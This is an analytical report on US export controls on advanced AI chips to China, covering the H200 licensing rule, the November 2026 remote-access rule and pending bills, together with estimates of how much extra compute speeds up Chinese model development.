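The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls and gives each type of controlled product a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, and anyone who sends either to China needs a licence. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but American law covers them because it extends to certain foreign products that depend on American technology.

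BIS classifies a chip mainly by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This makes different number formats comparable. NVIDIA's H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368 either way. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts.

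The rules also use *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to connect. Since October 2023, a chip has fallen under the main category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. According to *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023), these have either a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

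The H20 falls just outside all of these tests. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. If its silicon is the same size as the H200's, which EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* gives as 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit. SemiAnalysis described NVIDIA's chips for China as exactly at the limit on both measures.

The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit, and its density is about 19. IFP describes the chip as almost ten times over the threshold, which is correct if it is comparing TPP with the 1,600 figure.

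| Chip | Calculation | TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Licence, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Blackwell | about 5,000 × 8 | at least 40,000 | Officials normally refuse |
| Rubin | 17,500 × 8 | at least 140,000 | Officials normally refuse |

A chip under the limits may still need a licence, because BIS can impose that requirement on a particular product by notifying the company directly, as it did with NVIDIA's H20.

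### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip controls in October 2022. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the aim was to hold back China's military modernisation and state surveillance. BIS worried that AI models would help to design better weapons, not that criminals would misuse a public model. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the original limit combined a chip's processing power with how fast it exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA then made two chips for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800.

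A year later BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with the density test, which covered both chips. It also extended the controls to more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. When some firms asked for longer notice of new rules, BIS answered that six months' warning in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. NVIDIA responded to the new controls with another chip, the H20.

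American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce this rule. In April it had told NVIDIA to get a licence for the H20, and by July NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying deliveries would resume under an agreement with the government, according to Caixin Global (2025). Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives. In November Trump decided not to let NVIDIA sell China a version of its Blackwell chips.

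### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

Until then, officials had reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", refusing all but exceptional cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, meets both limits, and so does AMD's MI325X. Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit. Exporters must meet several conditions to qualify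 for case-by-case review, and officials may still refuse any application.

The volume cap limits exports of each chip model to half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, counted from the model's launch. A hypothetical company that had shipped 800,000 of a chip at home could send up to 400,000 to China. A chip that has sold well in America for two years therefore starts with a large allowance. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

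A US laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment before export to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. This prevents a company from shipping a stronger chip under the H200's name, but it doesn't show who will use the chips.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

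None of these conditions requires a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities or to add safeguards. One condition does bar a buyer that runs a cloud service from transferring weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop the company from publishing the weights for anyone to download. But BIS does not mention open release in the rule, and may only have wanted to prevent a cloud company from passing a model to a military customer.

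The payment took the form of a 25% tariff. NVIDIA's manufacturer in Taiwan ships the chips to the United States, where NVIDIA pays the tariff on import before they go to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that a shipment straight from another country to China still faces a presumption of denial.

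### Why the government allowed the sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by saying that American leadership in AI benefits national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a BIS statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Huang had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

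The argument about competitors depends on whether American chips would replace Chinese ones. Before the rule, IFP argued that American chips would mostly add to China's total supply, because Chinese factories could not make nearly enough AI chips to meet demand. IFP also expected Beijing to protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did, through purchasing requirements and restrictions on foreign chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 has confirmed that prediction and weakened Huang's case. As a result of that treatment, the sales have so far added much less computing power to mainland China than IFP feared.

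### How many chips arrived

American officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from NVIDIA and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a House committee and reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Ten companies had approval to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which would fit the committee's total.

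Deliveries were much smaller. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing began approving some imports case by case, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of what Washington allowed them to buy. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

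Hong Kong may be a convenient place for Chinese companies to keep H200s because the American and Chinese governments classify it differently. American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so a licence for a Chinese buyer can cover chips kept there. Beijing's import limits treat it as outside the mainland. A Chinese company that wanted to keep its H200s in Malaysia would have faced the presumption of denial under the American rules.

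NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. That figure may include Hopper chips other than the H200 (Financial Express, 2026). It is also hard to reconcile with the stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at $25,000 a chip, the low end of the price range Allen gave the Senate, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, less than a sixth of that stock. NVIDIA may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, or may not yet have counted chips that customers couldn't bring into mainland China.

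### NVIDIA stops shipping

On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A likely explanation is that Chinese customers could not take delivery. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused the chips even before the halt, The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Politics may also have played a part. Huang had resigned five days earlier in a scandal over his personal relationships, and the board set up a committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement.

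Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, after Trump intervened. He is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China, so his return raised the question of whether shipments would resume, but there was no sign of this by early December. The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* describes tighter restrictions in Washington and renewed calls for self-reliance in Chinese state media. On the day Huang came back, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over chip smuggling, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Senators from both parties asked Huang hostile questions on 3 December, and The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* mentions no new sales to China.

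The halt does not affect the H200s already in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them have more than four times the computing power of Alibaba's Zhangbei site and about four-fifths that of Meta's Prometheus. If Beijing lifted its import limits, Chinese developers could get computing power equal to most of a leading American data centre's without another shipment from NVIDIA.

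### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model over the internet on chips it rents in someone else's data centre, which is known as *remote access*. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology. After the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced NVIDIA chips without a licence, including chips that no Chinese company could buy, and rent them to Chinese developers.

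The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on 15 November 2026 to close off remote access to advanced AI chips, and it took effect four days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

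Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them for this purpose. The requirement covers all data centres outside the United States, including those that American companies run.

1. It identifies customers that are based in China, or whose ultimate parent company is. The rule treats Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo in the same way. Customers who rent through an intermediary count too.
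2. It adds up the TPP of the controlled chips that these customers can use. If it runs several data centres that share work as a single system, it must add them together.
3. If the total is more than 12,000,000, the supplier needs a licence to send the chips. If the chips are already there, the operator needs one before it starts renting them to Chinese companies above that level, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer.
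4. If it was already renting out that much before the rule, it has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence and continue.

For H100s or H200s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Under this control, a data centre in Japan could rent 700 H200s (about 11.1 million TPP) to Chinese companies without a licence. The operator would need a licence to rent them 800 (about 12.7 million TPP). 300 Blackwell chips are enough to reach the threshold, and 86 Rubins exceed it.

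This limit is low for training a large model. At the rate given earlier for GPT-4, 758 H100s would take about 20 months to complete one training run of that size. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and use them for separate experiments or to answer customers' requests. If it joined the data centres for one large training run, they would probably count as linked.

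Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (National Law Review, 2026). Licence applications get case-by-case review, so the rule is not an outright ban on renting to Chinese companies. How much they can rent will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

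The rule exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system may only rank, filter or suggest products or content, like the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. Software that generates new content does not qualify. Because the same chips can also train a chatbot, BIS will need a way to find out what customers run on them after it receives the report.

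The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up with forbidden users. This requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips or how few there are. Companies based in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. BIS may add more countries.

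The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights. It also tightened the checks chip factories must make before producing advanced designs for certain foreign customers.

The new rule could have a much larger financial effect than the H200 halt. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that it might reduce NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while licensed Hopper sales at the October quarter's rate would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. But Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will mainly move computing power from data centres that serve Chinese customers to other users.

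### Does BIS have the power to do this?

Lawyers doubt that current law supports the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, but renting out a chip does not move it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its authority to cloud services but has not passed. WilmerHale points out that this support implied the law needed changing.

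The 90-day requirement looks especially vulnerable to a court challenge. Data centres that bought their chips legally must now get a licence to continue an existing business, yet the rule doesn't identify which legal prohibition the licence would lift. Under the rule, operators without a licence only risk that they may "face future export restrictions". The threat could still work, because an operator that defied BIS might not get the next generation of chips. The control on new shipments seems safer in court, since BIS has long required licences when an exporter knows that a product will be used for a forbidden purpose.

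BIS also says that some earlier rentals were already illegal. It says an existing rule required a licence to supply chips for a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It told companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster says the agency's statements about past deals can be contested and advises companies to consider challenging parts of the rule during the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

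### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures and urged Washington to settle the dispute through talks. No countermeasures had followed by about 24 November, according to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*.

Beijing could retaliate without announcing anything new, by letting a suspended export ban resume. The ban covers shipments to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in semiconductors and ammunition, and its suspension was due to end on 27 November. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Huang's return probably won't change Beijing's calculation much. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US* that what matters most to China is whether Washington changes the restrictions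 themselves.

China's import limits have kept 600,000 American chips out of the mainland, which protects Chinese chipmakers' sales at home. The limits also make Chinese developers more dependent on chips rented abroad for computing power that domestic factories can't yet supply. The new rule, to which China objects, threatens that overseas supply.

### Chip bills before Congress

Several bills would write parts of this policy into law, so a president could not reverse them alone. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give BIS clear authority over cloud access, which would remove much of the doubt about the November rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act would codify limits on exports of the most advanced chips and require the government to verify that buyers don't support hostile military or surveillance activities. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment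 and press allies to adopt similar ones. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that these bills and the Chip Security Act, which concerns chip tracking, have bipartisan support.

Some lawmakers want to attach parts of the chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said after Huang's return that Congress would pass chip controls "one way or the other". Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

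## How additional chips change the speed of model development

The export rules limit the number and speed of the American chips a Chinese developer can use. Estimating how this affects the date of the developer's next model requires converting chips into arithmetic operations, which takes only multiplication, and then converting operations into months. The second step is harder because reasonable assumptions give answers that differ about fourfold.

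### The size of a training run

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

NVIDIA's H200 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed on 8-bit numbers. Chips run well below their peak in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A well-run cluster might achieve 40%. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so for 100,000 H200s:

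100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is three times the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer that did all the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, at the same share of peak performance, would get twice as much computation.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models released through the end of 2025. The last column of the table below shows how long the same 100,000 H200s would take to complete each training run.

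| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Time on 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 102 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19 days |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 30 hours |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative and is more confident about the other two. The largest runs have probably grown since then. If they doubled only every ten months, they passed 10²⁷ operations during 2026, and 100,000 H200s would need most of a year to complete a run of that size.

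Smaller clusters are still useful to a Chinese developer. By November, several Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which could complete seven training runs the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's in 90 days. A cluster of 758 H200s, the November rule's limit for rentals without a licence, would take more than five months to complete one.

### From extra compute to months

Suppose that the compute of leading developers grows by a factor *g* each year. If another developer's compute grows at the same rate and it suddenly gets *k* times as much, it reaches a level that it would otherwise have reached *t* years later, where *gᵗ* = *k*. Solving for *t* gives

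time saved in years = ln *k* / ln *g*

If compute grows fivefold each year, doubling a developer's chips saves ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

Doubling a developer's compute saves as much time as compute normally takes to double. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that demand for AI computing doubles every 6 to 10 months. As described earlier, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, doubling a developer's chips saves seven months rather than five. Extra chips save more time when growth is slower, because the developer would otherwise have waited longer to get them.

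The seven-month figure is the most recent, but it describes data centres, which companies use to serve customers as well as to train models. All of these estimates fall between five and ten months per doubling.

The benefit of a shipment also depends on how many chips the buyer already has. An extra 100,000 H200s would triple the compute of a developer that has 50,000, saving it 11 months at the seven-month rate. The same shipment would increase the compute of a developer that has a million H200s by a tenth, saving it one month. Selling chips to a Chinese company could therefore speed it up by much more than going without them would slow a large American one.

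### Checking the formula against real models

The formula is inaccurate when applied to the final training runs of rival companies. Kimi K2 Thinking took less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute, so the formula would put Moonshot at least three years behind xAI, but Moonshot released its model four months after Grok 4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping margins of error.

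The formula fails here because it leaves out progress that doesn't come from compute. Developers also find better training methods, data and ways to make a model reason, so a later model can do more with the same compute. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how much these improvements contribute. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, took almost the same training compute, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 5.7 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is about 11 points in the time between those two releases. Chinese developers therefore improved at about half the frontier's rate without larger training runs.

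If the other half came from extra compute, doubling a developer's chips would save between two and a half and five months, about half as long as the simple formula suggests. This estimate rests on one pair of models from different companies, and some of the improvement may have come from copying American models, but it is probably more accurate than the simple formula.

How much large training runs contribute to progress also changes over time. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Thezvi concludes from this measure, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. Most progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason. Pretraining then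 improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If large runs are again producing large gains, a shortage of chips will hold Chinese developers back more than it did in 2025.

### Experiments, customers and AI researchers

Developers also need chips to discover better methods, and OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest that this research takes far more compute than final training runs. Some of the progress that looks independent of compute in the comparison above therefore also came from compute, so halving the simple formula's result may be too large a reduction.

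Reinforcement learning, another large use of chips, has a model attempt scored tasks many times and then adjusts its weights to favour the approaches that scored well. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is more like running a model for customers than ordinary training. Chips with fast memory but modest arithmetic speed can do this well.

Because AI companies use some of their chips to serve customers, a shipment can increase their research compute by a larger proportion than their total compute. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100,000 chips and needs 60,000 of them for its customers, which leaves 40,000 for research. If it buys 100,000 more and customer demand stays the same, it has 140,000 chips for research, 3.5 times as many as before, though its total has only doubled. If it instead loses 30,000 of its original 100,000 chips and keeps all its customers,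 it has 10,000 left for research, a quarter of what it had before.

Serving a large model to customers takes many chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up of 64 or more chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A company without that many chips to spare can publish the weights and let other people run the model on their own chips. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks this partly explains why Chinese companies release their models openly, as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports. If he is right, chip controls may delay a Chinese model but also make its developer more likely to publish the weights, which would remove most of the model's safeguards. Ball thinks Chinese officials'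 failure to see the danger is a bigger reason for the open releases.

More chips speed up only some parts of development. Staff still have to collect data, find the causes of failures and decide what to try next. If computing takes up half of a six-month development cycle, doubling the chips shortens the cycle to four and a half months rather than three.

AI that helps with research could make an early advantage grow. Suppose one developer gets a model that speeds up its research by 50%, and a rival gets an equally good model six months later. The first developer does nine months' work in those six months, so its lead has grown from six months to nine by the time the rival gets its model. Extra chips now could then speed up development more than the same chips a year later, and the formula would understate their effect.

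The speed-up in AI research may also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who said in a personal capacity that much of the speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Chinese developers will need fewer chips to catch up if the more efficient methods spread to China, but if American companies keep them secret, the American lead will grow even if Chinese companies get more chips.

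### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American one in early December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka used a general index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

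Other measures give longer gaps:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks they can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability, average since January | 4 months |
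| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months |

The differences partly reflect when each gap is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Fable 5.1 had reached only 64 days earlier. The gap then grew by a day each day because Moonshot's model stayed the same. An average over several months includes these waits between releases, so it is usually longer than the gap on release day.

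Epoch AI's seven-month average also goes back to 2023, and the gap between Chinese and American models ranged from 4 to 14 months over that period. Its more recent comparison of open-weight with closed models gave a shorter gap of four months, up from three in October 2025 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap but are not identical.

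The choice of skill affects the estimated gap even more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI found a similar spread within the cyber skills of the earlier GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks but only one from November 2025 on long attacks. These cyber measures are more relevant to misuse than Raschka's, and they suggest that American developers have a longer lead in dangerous skills than in general ability.

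Chinese models may also do better on tests that their developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train on similar questions. Since Raschka's index is a general benchmark score, it may understate the practical gap.

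When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Raschka's method put it 95 days behind. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed six months and thought four was the minimum, allowing for the model doing better on benchmarks than in practical use. Both approaches compare released models. Companies in either country may have better unreleased models, which would change the gap in ways that outsiders can't measure.

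Some apparent changes in the gap come from changes to the tests. In September, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' main index. By late November the difference was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). But Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index with a fixed set of tests.

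The difference in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, models gain about five points on Epoch AI's index in four months. But Epoch AI found that open-weight models were eight points behind on average in early 2026, when the gap was four months, so the leading closed models must have been improving faster than their long-run rate. If progress speeds up further, Chinese developers could stay four months behind while the difference in ability continues to grow.

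*“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that today's gap between American and Chinese models is also a poor guide to what would happen if American developers slowed down. Chinese progress that depends on American models and chips would slow too, while progress from China's own researchers, data and computing power would continue.

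### How much of the world's compute each country has

In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue of known AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The true shares could be quite different, because the catalogue covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total and Chinese companies have good reason to hide what they own. But the ratio between the two countries' largest known sites was similar in the first half of 2026, when Meta's Prometheus had nearly six times the computing power of Alibaba's Zhangbei.

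Shares by location also understate what Chinese developers can use, because the chips Moonshot uses to train a model in a Malaysian data centre count towards Malaysia's share. For the same reason, a tighter limit on rentals could slow Chinese developers without changing China's share.

New chips are divided less evenly between the two countries than existing ones. IFP's December 2025 analysis of Hopper sales estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, raising China's share of the two countries' new computing power from 2–5% to 13–45%. The result depends on how many chips Chinese companies would buy and on whether developers learn to use 4-bit arithmetic, which favours the newer American chips.

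Even the smallest fall in these ranges, from 21 times to 6.7 times, is about threefold. If a threefold rise in Chinese compute caused the whole fall, the simple formula would give a saving of 8 to 16 months, or half that if better methods account for half of progress. The effect on total compute would be smaller, because Chinese companies would also have the chips they owned or rented before 2026.

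Del Sozzo and colleagues compared individual chips rather than countries, and calculated that the relaxed rules would reduce the performance gap between the best American chip and the best one available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match the H20 and H200, respectively, if the best American chip has a total processing performance of about 56,000. Rubin, a newer American chip, has since widened the H200's gap to about nine times, though buyers can make up for slower chips by buying more of them.

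### What the H200 sales changed

IFP's estimate assumed unrestricted sales, but Beijing has kept most of the H200s out of the mainland, including the roughly 600,000 in Hong Kong. The outcome on the mainland has so far been much closer to IFP's scenario without exports.

The difference is clearer for a single company. Suppose a Chinese developer already has the computing power of 100,000 H200s. The table shows how much time an additional shipment would save it, using the range of growth rates above. The last column assumes that half of all progress comes from better methods.

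| Extra chips | Compute multiplied by | Simple formula | With half from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H200s, as several companies received | 1.1 | about 1 month | about 2 weeks |
| 60,000 H200s, a tenth of the Hong Kong stock | 1.6 | 4–7 months | 2–3 months |
| 100,000 H200s, a company's reported allowance | 2 | 5–10 months | 3–5 months |
| 100,000 Blackwells | 3.5 | 9–18 months | 5–9 months |

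The chips that reached the mainland probably saved each of these companies weeks rather than months. If Beijing let in the stock in Hong Kong and ten companies shared it equally, each might save two or three months. That is a large part of the American lead, which is three to seven months by most measures, though American developers would keep advancing. A company that started with fewer chips would save more time.

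A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H200, so the same number of chips would save the hypothetical company nearly twice as much time. Much of the American lead could disappear if several Chinese developers each received 100,000 of them. The US government's refusal to sell Blackwell chips therefore affects the speed of Chinese development more than its decision on the H200.

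### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Executives at leading Chinese companies have named chips as their main problem. Allen told the US Senate that Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources was the most severe problem. Wang expected tighter American controls to widen the gap in AI adoption between the two countries in the short term. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had blamed the chip bans a year earlier. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, which Allen attributed to training on NVIDIA's weakened H800 instead of the H100.

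If Liang was right, Chinese developers had effective use of only a quarter to a half of their compute. The simple formula gives a delay of 5 to 20 months, or 3 to 10 months if that estimate is halved. Most measured gaps fall within the lower range, though this doesn't prove that chips caused them. Executives also have a reason to blame chips, since doing so is less embarrassing than admitting that a rival has better researchers.

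Kimi K3 is the main evidence that developers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released K3, which early assessments put level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the shortage had forced Moonshot to build more efficient software, and that a small, skilled team could greatly reduce the compute needed to train a leading model. SemiAnalysis' founder, Dylan Patel, agreed that the team's research had made up for much of its compute shortage.

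The Decoder also reports facts that weaken this argument. Patel pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot's success does not clearly show what a developer can do without them. Moonshot may have saved compute in training, but Kimi K3 used a lot of it to answer each request. It cost $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Thezvi adds that a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so the model was impressive but did not show that China had begun to catch up faster.

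The November rule on overseas data centres is a more direct test. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company now expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

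If Moonshot lost half its computing power and each major model needed a fixed amount, one would expect a delay of six months. The simple formula gives a similar result for halving a developer's compute. But the six-month estimate assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule allows small rentals and lets larger ones continue under licence. Moonshot could also keep releasing smaller updates, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

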